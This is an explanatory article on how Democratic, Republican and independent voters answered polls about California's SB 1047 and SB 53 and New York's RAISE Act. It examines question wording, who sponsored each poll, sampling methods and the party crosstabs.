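# What voters of each party told pollsters about California's and New York's frontier AI bills

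## What were the three bills, and how does a poll measure support for them?

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California and New York wrote rules for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The bills define these models by the computing power or money used to train them, or by the size of the company that develops them. California's legislature passed the first bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A narrower California bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December. During the debates, several organisations, most with a stake in the outcome, paid pollsters to ask voters about the bills.

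The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, claimed that SB 1047 had "overwhelming, bipartisan support" in public polling. A bill can have a large majority behind it in a Democratic state without much Republican support, so whether the support was bipartisan depends on how Republican voters answered and exactly what the pollster asked them.

### What the bills required

SB 1047 would have regulated how companies build a model as well as what they disclose about it. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required a developer, before training began, to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm",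 such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The Attorney General could have sued for damages and, where a violation had done harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, for penalties proportional to the cost of training. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations updating the bill's definitions.

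Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it selected models by cost and scale regardless of their use, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). But he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". A voter who tells a pollster that AI companies need safety rules is therefore expressing a view that Newsom shared, even though he vetoed the bill.

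Newsom then convened a working group of academics and policy experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on its June 2025 report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, but the bill sets no standard for the framework's quality. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Developers of any size whose models pass the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the bill legally protects employee whistleblowers. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. The California Governor's Office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial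 intelligence industry* (2025), presents the law as filling a gap the federal government had left.

The two California bills differ enough that someone could sensibly support one and oppose the other. Both include whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. SB 1047 would also have required a company to test for dangerous capabilities and hold back a model that was too risky, or face a lawsuit. SB 53 instead requires the company to disclose its precautions and report its accidents. It has no shutdown requirement, compulsory outside audit or new regulatory board, and Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that it creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause.

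New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, came from State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model, review them each year and disclose safety incidents, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a bill closer to California's law and reportedly threatened to veto this one or replace its entire text with California's. Bores negotiated a compromise with her, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final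 law keeps some stricter New York features, including a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes who the June version of the bill covered. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the later threshold and fines. In the table, "operations" are the individual calculations a computer performs to train a model.

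| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the heavier duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | June 2025: developers of frontier models with over $100 million in total training compute costs. Final: the same $500 million revenue line as SB 53 for large developers |
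| Scale of harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous conduct | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | June 2025: 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | Final: 72 hours |
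| Highest civil penalty for a developer's safety violation | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | June 2025: $10 million, then $30 million. Final: $1 million, then $3 million |
| Source | California Legislature | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | Hunton; IAPP; Morrison Foerster; New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) |

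For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's percentages come to $10 million and $30 million, the same figures as in the June RAISE Act. The two bills that became law ended up with far lower amounts.

### Which version did voters hear about?

Legislators kept changing all three bills while pollsters were asking about them. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between 5 June and 22 August 2024 alone. Early drafts created a new state division to oversee frontier models. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, describes how amendments replaced it with the nine-member board, moved enforcement to the Attorney General and narrowed what the state could do before any harm occurred. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance". The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell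 Silicon Valley fears* (2024) described the August amendments as an attempt to make the bill more acceptable to the industry.

Wiener announced amendments to SB 53 on 9 July 2025 that added the working group's transparency recommendations, according to Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group behind the bill. By September, after opponents objected, the bill no longer required independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and its maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) also show a subtler change. An earlier version required a protocol describing "in specific detail" the testing procedures a developer used to assess catastrophic risks. The later version calls for a description of how the developer "approaches" a list of matters, starting with national and international standards.

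In New York, the confusion continued after the bill was signed. Hochul had signed the June text, but Gounardes and Bores described the agreed replacement, with its $3 million fine for repeat violations, in their press release of 19 December 2025. The amending act, in the New York State Senate's copy, repeals the June text and replaces it with a new article. A pollster who asked about "the RAISE Act" that winter could have described either version in good faith.

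Almost no respondents will have read a bill of this kind, so they judge the pollster's description. That description is usually a few sentences long, and it may fit the bill as it stood in May better than the version that reached the governor. A question about mandatory safety testing fits every version of SB 1047 but overstates what SB 53 requires. Interpreting a result therefore requires knowing the question's wording and the interview dates.

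### Reading a poll by party

The figure in a headline is normally the topline, the result for the whole sample. A crosstab breaks that result down by group, here by party. Readers can learn little about Republicans from the topline alone. If a sample is 45% Democratic, 25% Republican and 30% neither, a topline of 70% could mean that 70% of each group support the bill, or that 84% of Democrats, 69% of the unaffiliated and 45% of Republicans do. The party gap, which is Democratic support minus Republican support on the same question, is zero in the first case and 39 points in the second.

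Who counts as a Republican depends partly on the pollster's definition. A poll can group respondents by party identification, which is the party they name when asked, or by registration, which is the party they put on an official form, perhaps decades ago. A lifelong registered Republican may now call herself an independent, and a voter registered with no party may vote Republican every time. Some pollsters also ask independents which party they lean towards and count them with that party, which enlarges the Republican group and changes its make-up. Crosstabs that use different definitions are not strictly comparable.

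Polls also differ in the population their samples represent. Registered voters are everyone on the voter rolls. Likely voters are the smaller group the pollster expects to vote, based on their stated intentions, their voting history or both. The choice of population matters most in election forecasts, but it can also change the results of an issue poll, because people who vote regularly differ in age and political interest from those who don't.

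Pollsters find these people in two main ways. An online panel consists of people who have signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. The pollster picks a suitable mix of them and then weights the answers so that groups with too few respondents count for more. This is cheap and fast, but people who volunteer may differ from other voters in ways the pollster hasn't measured, and weighting can't correct for those differences. A voter-file sample starts from the official list of registered voters, which in states with party registration, such as California and New York, also shows each voter's party, if any. The pollster contacts people on the list by phone, text or email, but most never reply.

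The margin of error expresses how far a result may differ from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled, and does not include bias from slanted questions. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* support the bill, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 respondents and support near 50%, that is about 3 points either way. If 250 of them are Republicans, the margin on the Republican figure is about 6 points. The margin on the gap between those 250 Republicans and, say, 450 Democrats combines the error of both groups and is nearly 8 points, so an apparent gap of 5 could be due to chance. Weighting usually widens these margins, and the formula is at best an approximation for an online panel that is not a random sample.

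A poll's support figure depends partly on how it treats people who are not sure. Suppose half of Republicans support a bill, a quarter oppose it and a quarter are not sure. The pollster can correctly report either 50% support or, leaving out the undecided, 67%. With some people undecided, Republican support below 50% does not necessarily mean that most Republicans oppose a bill. If the questionnaire has no "not sure" option, some of the undecided will pick a side anyway, and on a subject as unfamiliar as training thresholds for AI models, they may choose the side that the question's wording favors.

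### Who paid for the polls

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is a think tank that favours stronger government regulation of AI and publishes frequent surveys on the subject. Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic policy, particularly for CalCompute, and its national affiliate is the Economic Security Project.

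The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, opposed SB 1047. After Newsom vetoed it, CalChamber thanked him and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". Its position on SB 53 was to oppose the bill unless legislators amended it.

The word "sponsor" has two meanings here. A poll sponsor commissions or pays for a survey. In California, a bill's co-sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs the bill and helps to draft it, while the legislator who carries the bill is its author. The director of Economic Security California Action, for example, introduced herself at an SB 53 hearing as "a proud co-sponsor of the bill", according to the transcript CalMatters published. In New York, "sponsor" means the legislator, which is why MultiState calls Bores the sponsor.

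Her organisation had also co-sponsored SB 1047, with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice (now Encode AI). The three responded jointly to the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). So in some of these polls, an organisation that had helped draft the bill also paid for the question that described it to voters.

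## How did California voters of each party answer on SB 1047?

Supporters of AI regulation ran or commissioned three California polls in 2024 that put Republican support for SB 1047 at 73% in May, 44% in July and 57% in early August. Republican opponents did not outnumber supporters in any of them. The figures vary too widely to average, because the pollsters described the bill differently and found their respondents in different ways. The July poll has the most detail on which parts of the bill Republicans liked.

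### Republican support from poll to poll

Polling began before SB 1047 existed. In September 2023, Wiener introduced a forerunner, SB 294, which set out what a later bill should do. The next month, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) and Encode Justice, which went on to co-sponsor SB 1047, asked Californians about several of SB 294's provisions. They published the results in AIPI's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*.

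David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) summarises interviews the firm conducted in May 2024, the week the state Senate first passed SB 1047. The memo does not name a client, but the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, commissioned the poll. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked about the bill by name in July, and its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives the answers to all 15 questions by party. AIPI polled again in early August and announced the results in a press release, *Poll*.

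| | SB 294 provision | SB 1047, May | SB 1047, July | SB 1047, early August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview dates | 25–26 October 2023 | 18–22 May 2024 | 9 July 2024 | 4–5 August 2024 |
| Sample | 1,105 Californians | 800 likely voters | 1,000 Californians | 1,000 voters |
| Mode | Web panel | Phone and online, from the voter file | Web panel | Online |
| Margin of error, whole sample | ±4.4 | ±3.5 | ±5.2 | ±4.9 |
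| All: support | 74% | 77% | 59% | 65% |
| All: oppose | 7% | Not given | 20% | 25% |
| Democrats: support | 76% | 82% | 71% | 72% |
| Independents: support | 68% | 73% | 51% | 62% |
| Republicans: support | 76% | 73% | 44% | 57% |
| Party gap (points) | 0 | 9 | 27 | 15 |
| Source | AI Policy Institute | David Binder Research | AI Policy Institute | AI Policy Institute |

The 2023 figures cover only one proposal, requiring AI companies to test and certify powerful models, which Republicans and Democrats backed equally. The closest item in the July 2024 poll was about making companies test large models for the potential to cause catastrophic harm, which 75% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans supported. Democratic support was almost the same as nine months earlier, while Republican support was 17 points lower. Republicans may have become less supportive of the idea, but the two results are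 not closely comparable. The July item named a specific bill and followed a question that included arguments from the bill's opponents, and some of the difference may be chance.

The May poll is the best evidence for strong Republican support. David Binder Research surveyed likely November voters from the voter file by phone, text and email, in English and Spanish. Across the whole sample, 55% said they strongly supported the proposal. After hearing more about its core provisions, 82% were in favour, and support rose by a few points in each party. Two-thirds also said they did not trust technology companies to give safety enough attention. The firm called the bipartisan support rare for the time.

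But Binder's respondents heard a description of only part of the bill. It said that companies would have to test their most powerful systems, add reasonable safeguards if a system could cause a catastrophe, and answer to the Attorney General if they failed to do so. It left out the Frontier Model Division, a state office that the bill at the time would have created to oversee developers. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) nevertheless cited the result that September as 77% of California voters favouring the bill. It is safer to read Binder's 73% as Republican support for testing and safeguards enforced by the Attorney General.

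In July, AIPI named the bill and summarised the arguments for and against it before asking voters for their view. Republicans supported it by 44% to 33%, with 23% not sure. Among Republicans who had an opinion, the split was 57% to 43%. Democrats supported it by 71% to 10%. Support in July was bipartisan only in the sense that more Republicans supported the bill than opposed it, and it was "overwhelming" only among Democrats.

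The AI Policy Institute's announcement, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, gives the Democratic and independent figures for the bill but leaves out the Republican figure of 44%. Its only Republican number is the 66% who supported requiring safety measures. It also calls the sample "voters", while the published results use "respondents". It reports 73% support for catastrophic-harm testing, but the published results show 67% for testing and 73% for emergency shutdown, so someone probably copied the wrong line. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, released the same poll in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) and described the support as broad and overwhelming.

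### Did Republicans warm to the bill in August?

Republican support for SB 1047 in AIPI's polls rose from 44% to 57% between 9 July and 5 August. The share of Republicans who said they agreed more with the bill's supporters than with its opponents rose from 42% to 64%. News about a state technology bill seems unlikely to have persuaded a fifth of the state's Republicans in four weeks.

Another possible explanation is that more people in the August sample were willing to choose a side, either because of who answered or because of how AIPI asked the question. Support for the bill rose from 59% to 65%, and opposition rose from 20% to 25%. The share who took neither side fell from 22% to 10%. Among people with an opinion, support fell from about 75% to 72%.

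The same thing may have happened among Republicans. AIPI's August release gives Republican support as 57% but does not give opposition. If all other Republicans opposed the bill, the split was 57% to 43%, the same as in July with undecided voters excluded. If some were undecided, the split was more favourable to the bill. The two polls are therefore compatible with little or no change among Republicans who had a view, but also with a real rise in support, and sampling error makes the comparison less certain still. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 53% Republican support in September, between the two earlier figures, using a questionnaire AIPI wrote jointly with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill.

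Press coverage in late August cited another AIPI figure, 70% support for the bill, from AIPI's third poll on SB 1047, which had a margin of error of about 4.2 points. That figure covers all respondents, so it does not show how Republicans answered. The early-August AIPI release also contains a 70% figure, but that is the share of respondents who agreed more with supporters' arguments. The 64% figure for Republicans comes from that earlier question and measures agreement with the arguments, not support for the bill.

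Political scientists at USC, Cal State Long Beach and Cal Poly Pomona, who were outside the dispute over the bill, interviewed 1,685 likely voters between 12 and 25 September, while it was on Newsom's desk. USC's *State poll* (2024) found that 56.9% supported the bill and 14.7% opposed it, with a margin of error of 2.4 points. These overall figures are close to AIPI's from July, which makes it harder to dismiss AIPI's result as the product of a pollster friendly to the bill.

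The university's announcement does not split the answers by party, but its overall figures limit how many Republicans could have opposed the bill. In the same sample, 33.7% planned to vote for Donald Trump. Even if every opponent of the bill had been a Trump voter, about 44% of Trump voters would have opposed it. The true share was presumably lower, since some Democrats and independents opposed the bill too. Not all Trump voters are Republicans, or the reverse, but the groups overlap heavily, so the result suggests that most Republicans did not oppose the bill. It does not show that most supported it, because more than a quarter of the whole sample took neither side.

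### Which parts of the bill divided the parties?

In its July questionnaire, AIPI asked about the bill as a whole, then about eight of its elements individually. It gave no arguments for or against these elements. The table orders them by the gap between the parties.

| Element of SB 1047 | Democrats: support | Independents: support | Republicans: support | Republicans: oppose | Republicans: not sure | Party gap (points) |
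|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown capability | 79% | 67% | 70% | 8% | 22% | 9 |
| Testing large models for catastrophic harm | 75% | 59% | 59% | 13% | 29% | 16 |
| Safety measures against hazardous capabilities | 83% | 66% | 66% | 9% | 24% | 17 |
| Cybersecurity, testing, safety protocols and risk management | 83% | 61% | 66% | 13% | 21% | 17 |
| Liability for catastrophic harms | 80% | 60% | 63% | 12% | 25% | 17 |
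| Public cloud computing platform | 64% | 43% | 46% | 15% | 39% | 18 |
| Cloud providers track who builds AI models and assess risks | 70% | 47% | 49% | 17% | 34% | 21 |
| New Frontier Model Division | 68% | 43% | 36% | 23% | 41% | 32 |

*Source: AI Policy Institute, July 2024.*

Most Republicans supported all five duties that would fall directly on AI developers. They backed liability for catastrophic harm by 63% to 12%, even though it was one of the provisions the industry fought hardest. Support for a shutdown capability was 70%, close to the 73% in Binder's poll, and the party gap was the same 9 points. The May and July polls therefore look less contradictory, since most Republicans favoured duties on companies whether Binder or AIPI described them.

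Republican support for the Frontier Model Division was much lower, at 36% to 23%. Democratic support was also lower than for most of the developer duties, but by much less. Compared with support for liability, support for the division was 12 points lower among Democrats and 27 points lower among Republicans. Because the same people answered both questions, sampling error is less likely to explain this difference than it would be for a difference between two polls. The July figures therefore suggest that the parties disagreed more about creating a state body to supervise AI companies than about what the companies should have to do.

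Another question in the July poll supports this reading. AIPI asked whether California should lead on regulating AI or avoid harsh regulations that could push companies out of the state. Democrats chose leading by 71% to 11% and Republicans by 38% to 29%. The 33-point gap between the parties in support for state leadership was the widest in the poll. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), a memo on the Chamber of Commerce's rival poll, reported that likely voters preferred federal to state policy on AI by two to one, but it gave no party figures.

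The public cloud platform would also have been a state project, but its party gap of 18 points is about the same as for the developer duties. Republicans liked the platform somewhat better than the Frontier Model Division (46% against 36%), while Democrats liked it slightly less (64% against 68%). Republicans may therefore have been put off by a new regulator in particular, rather than by state projects in general, but it is hard to be sure with only one item about a new regulator. Unfamiliarity could also have played a part, since 41% of Republicans were not sure about the division, more than for any other element. Republicans who did have an opinion still favoured it by about three to two.

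The AI Policy Institute also broke the July answers down by age, sex and education, and party did not always produce the largest gap. On the bill as a whole, the party gap was 27 points, far larger than any of the others. Graduates were 7 points more supportive than non-graduates, and women 3 points more supportive than men. On emergency shutdown, Democrats and Republicans differed by 9 points, less than the gaps by age, education and sex. People aged 65 or over were 14 points more supportive than those under 45, graduates 12 points more supportive than non-graduates, and men 11 points more supportive than women. On the Frontier Model Division, party again produced the largest gap, at 32 points, compared with 10 for education.

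Independents answered much like Republicans on most elements of the bill. Their support was within 7 points of Republicans' on every item and slightly lower on several, including shutdown and liability. In July, at least, the party gap mostly reflects unusually high Democratic support. Republicans were more likely than independents to oppose the bill as a whole, though, by 33% to 24%.

The August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, the element that had divided the parties most in the July answers. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) argued against removing it. In AIPI's early-August poll, 56% of voters wanted to keep the division and 16% wanted it gone, and the institute's director, Daniel Colson, cited opposition to such changes as a reason to leave the bill alone. AIPI's release did not break the poll result down by party. A breakdown would have helped because in July only 36% of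 Republicans supported the division, compared with 53% of all respondents.

### What did Republicans want politicians to do?

AIPI's July poll also asked what elected officials should do with the bill, and Republicans gave less support on these questions than when asked their opinion of it. They wanted Newsom to sign it by 38% to 28%, and wanted their state legislators to vote for it by 39% to 25%. About a third were not sure in each case.

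Fewer Republicans wanted Newsom to sign the bill or legislators to vote for it than the 44% who supported the bill itself, mainly because more were undecided. Opposition was also lower than the 33% who opposed the bill. Leaving out the undecided, 57% of Republicans supported the bill, 58% wanted Newsom to sign it and 61% wanted legislators to vote for it. These answers don't suggest that Republicans who liked the bill turned against it when asked whether it should become law. But counting the undecided, less than half of Republicans wanted it to become law.

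The gap between the parties was 28 points on whether Newsom should sign the bill and 17 points on whether legislators should vote for it. Nearly all of the difference comes from Democrats, 66% of whom wanted Newsom to sign the bill but only 56% of whom wanted legislators to vote for it. Democrats were less decided about the legislators' vote, while Republicans gave almost the same answer to both questions.

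Asked in July how aggressively SB 1047 would regulate AI, 53% of Republicans said "just right", 23% said not aggressively enough and 23% said too aggressively. This is weaker evidence of Republican support than it seems, because the published results for this question contain no "not sure" answers, although about a third of the same Republicans had no view on whether Newsom should sign the bill. "Just right" was probably a comfortable choice for people who knew little about it.

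AIPI also asked how a state representative's support for SB 1047 would affect respondents' votes in the next election. Among Democrats, 47% said it would make them more likely to vote for that representative and 11% said less likely. Among Republicans, 30% said more likely, 25% said less likely, and 45% said it would make no difference.

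## How did wording and the poll's sponsor change the answer?

Polls of Californians between May and September 2024 found support for SB 1047 ranging from 28% to 77%. Public opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in four months. The 77% came from a question that described the bill much as its supporters did, and the 28% from one that described it as its opponents did. The two polls whose published question gave arguments from both sides found 59% and 62% support.

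| | Binder, May | AIPI, July | Chamber of Commerce, August | AIPI with Dean Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' duties | Test before release; add "reasonable safeguards" | Conduct safety tests | Implement "orders from state bureaucrats" | Safety protocols, audits, certifying compliance |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Liability for catastrophic harm if precautions were lacking | Fines of "tens of millions of dollars" | Lawsuits by the Attorney General |
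| New state body | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Regulatory agency" | "State board" |
| Who must comply | Developers of the "most powerful AI systems" | Developers of "advanced AI" | "Small startup companies" | Developers of "large AI models" |
| Case for the bill | Examples of catastrophic harm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Case against the bill | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All: support / oppose | 77% / not given | 59% / 20% | 28% / 46% | 62% / 25% |
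| Republicans: support | 73% | 44% | Not given | 53% |
| Source | David Binder Research | AI Policy Institute | Rosenblatt | AI Policy Institute |

None of the four questions included the bill's $100 million threshold for training costs, so respondents had to guess from words such as "large" or "small startup" which companies the bill would affect.

### How well did Binder and AIPI describe the bill?

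David Binder Research began its interviews two days after the state Senate amended the bill on 16 May. It gave voters three examples of catastrophes that testing might reveal: disrupting the financial system, shutting down the power grid and creating biological weapons. These examples match the bill's text fairly closely. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the version of 3 July, lists biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among its critical harms. It also contains Binder's phrase "reasonable safeguards".

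Binder's question was one-sided because it included no argument against the bill and didn't mention that compliance might cost anything. It also left out the Frontier Model Division, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee described as a part of the state's Department of Technology that would review developers' annual certification reports. Few people will object to "reasonable" safeguards against a biological weapon unless they are given a reason to.

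David Binder Research's memo does not include the extra information that raised support to 82%, and it mentions no opposing arguments. The rise therefore shows that voters liked the proposal more after hearing more about it, but not how well their support would survive a campaign against it. Although legislators had amended the bill repeatedly by September, the Economic Security Project reused Binder's description almost word for word in its national YouGov poll that month.

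AIPI's July question came closer to the debate that voters might have heard. AIPI told respondents that supporters believed powerful models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. It said that opponents believed the bill would harm innovation, create red tape, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest, and that they accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering".

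That phrase could have swayed respondents either way. It gave them a reason to distrust the supporters, but it also made the opponents sound as if they were attacking people instead of the bill. Without the threshold, respondents also could not judge the claim about small developers, which probably hurt the bill. On the other side, AIPI described the bill with the reassuring phrase "appropriate precautions", then used almost the same words in the supporters' argument.

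AIPI also made the bill sound milder than it was. It described liability for developers who failed to take precautions and whose models then caused catastrophic harm. But under the text of 3 July, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty for any violation from 2026 onwards, even if it caused no harm. Developers would also have had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, a provision AIPI left out. AIPI mentioned the Frontier Model Division only in a later question.

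### The Chamber of Commerce's poll

The Chamber's pollster, Bold Decision, interviewed 1,005 likely voters online from 9 to 12 August 2024, with a margin of error of about 3.1 points. The California Legislature's list of versions shows no amendments to the bill between 3 July and 19 August, so the Chamber's respondents were judging the same text as AIPI's respondents in July and early August.

Bold Decision first asked people how much they had heard about AI, and 42% said a lot while 45% said some. It did not report how many had heard of SB 1047. Asked about AI in general, 33% had a positive view, 26% had a negative view and 37% were neutral.

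The next question presented favorable claims about AI before respondents were asked about the bill. It described California as a global leader in innovation and said many people expected AI to benefit everyday consumers. It then cited unnamed experts who estimated that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and "up to 11 million new jobs" within five years, or more than one job for every four Californians. Respondents then rated how important it was for the state to lead the AI industry, and 80% said very or somewhat important.

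They then read that lawmakers had proposed a new agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars if they failed to carry out bureaucrats' orders, and that "some say" burdensome regulations might drive investment and jobs away. When Bold Decision asked for their view "given everything you just read", 28% were in support, 46% were opposed and 26% were neutral. Strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 21% to 11%.

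Someone who had just agreed that California should lead an industry worth millions of jobs would have found it awkward to support a bill that might drive the industry away. The question order probably lowered support further, but to measure the size of that effect, Bold Decision would have had to ask some respondents about the bill first.

Rosenblatt's memo claims that likely voters "express great concern" that bills like SB 1047 could hamper innovation and cost jobs, but none of its five questions measures that concern. Bold Decision raised the concern itself, telling respondents that "some say" this, before asking them about the bill.

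### Was it a push poll?

The Chamber promoted the 46% figure just before the legislature's final votes on the bill, and Politico's California newsletter reported it. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist sympathetic to the bill, obtained the full question and printed it in The American Prospect. He wrote that the Chamber had not published the full results at first and had added them later without announcing it.

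Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told Lovely that the question was badly biased, and was surprised that it had produced only 46% opposition. Teri Olle, director of the bill's co-sponsor Economic Security California Action, similarly noted that even such a leading question had failed to produce a majority against the bill. The 46% is a share of all respondents, including those who were neutral. Among those who took a side, 62% were opposed.

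Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted its financial penalties. The amounts are accurate, since even for the cheapest new model the bill covered, the penalty could have been about $10 million, or $30 million for a later violation.

Her defence fails on the question of who would have to pay. Lovely wrote that the bill's $100 million threshold was more than the estimated cost of any known model. The July text also covered anyone who took a model above that threshold and trained it further with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. But that much computing is almost a third of the threshold for a new model, and few small startups could have afforded it. The bill's findings mention startups as businesses that should have access to computing power.

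The Chamber's description of the state's role was partly right. The California Assembly analysis from that summer describes amendments that put the Frontier Model Division under a new Board of Frontier Models, which had five members in the July text. Calling this a new regulatory agency is a fair simplification, though both bodies would have been part of an existing agency.

The division would have reviewed companies' certifications, issued guidance that they had to consider, charged fees and updated the definition of covered models, but it would not have decided how companies could develop their models. Companies would have written their own safety protocols. They could have been fined for violating the law, after a lawsuit by the Attorney General. The bill gave the division no power to issue the "orders" in the Chamber's question.

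Lovely's own correction also matches the wrong version of the bill. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. This fits the bill the Assembly passed in late August, but the 3 July text, which was current when Bold Decision asked its question, did not make penalties depend on harm or an imminent threat.

The argument that companies would leave was a prediction, so the bill's text could neither support nor refute it. Nine days after the interviews ended, the California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) publicised an analysis by Encina Advisors, which concluded that large parts of California's AI industries would shut down or move away if the bill passed. Researchers at leading AI companies told Lovely that this was nonsense, and he pointed out that the bill would apply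 to anyone doing business in the state. Opponents were making the argument sincerely enough that a pollster could fairly include it, but Bold Decision included no argument for the bill.

Strictly speaking, a push poll is campaigning disguised as a survey, and the people behind it have little interest in the answers. Bold Decision interviewed a sample of ordinary size and reported the answers, so its poll was a real survey with a heavily leading question. Binder's question was also leading, but it described the bill more accurately. Lovely quoted the Chamber's wording in full but cited Binder's 77% without quoting any of the question.

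### How sponsors used their polls

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is open about wanting to influence opinion as well as measure it. In the standard description of itself printed in its early-August release, AIPI says that the field lacks an organisation to "gauge and shape public opinion" and that it will fill that role. It also describes polling as a way to build relationships with lawmakers and "pressure lawmakers to take action". These aims give readers a reason to check which questions AIPI asked and which results it promoted. They do not make its figures false, and AIPI published its July questions and answers in full.

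In early August, AIPI based several questions on amendments that the AI company Anthropic had proposed. 69% of voters wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% preferred to hold companies liable only after a catastrophe. Broad whistleblower protections also had 69% support, against 17% for narrow ones. On the bill's overall strictness, 55% said it was good policy as it stood and 23% wanted it moderated. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill without the companies' changes.

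Most of these questions asked people to choose between more protection and less, in a dispute that few of them are likely to have followed. A voter who would rather prevent a catastrophe than sue after one does not necessarily reject a particular amendment. AIPI's release gives only overall figures for these questions, so it doesn't show whether Republicans agreed.

The choice of headlines also mattered. In its July announcement, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) stressed that tech workers supported the bill by 64% to 17%. The crosstabs in AIPI (2024) show that they were less enthusiastic than other respondents about some of the details. A majority still supported testing large models for catastrophic harm, but by 60% to 23%, compared with 68% to 9% among everyone else. Only 49% thought the bill's strictness was about right, against 62% of other respondents. The tech group may have been small,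 but a pollster hired by the bill's opponents could have written a different headline from the same table.

### A question written with a critic

The September poll is the best available check on AIPI's wording, because Colson wrote the questions with Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center and sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI surveyed 1,018 likely voters through online panels on 13 and 14 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Respondents supported the bill by 62% to 25%. Support was 68% among Democrats, 58% among independents and 53% among Republicans.

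Their question gave the bill's official title, which includes "Safe and Secure Innovation", and then listed safety protocols, audits and certification of compliance. It also mentioned the new state board and the Attorney General's power to sue. The opponents' case came first. They argued that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition, innovation and safety research. The supporters' case was much the same as in July. The question did not include the phrase "fear mongering" or the prediction that companies would leave California.

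This description matches the final bill more closely than any of the other three descriptions matches the version it covered. Its least accurate phrase is that the board would "regulate these AI models". The blogger thezvi writes in *Guide to SB 1047* that the board would issue regulations on audits but only non-binding guidance on preventing risks. If the phrase had any effect, it probably made the bill sound more intrusive than it was.

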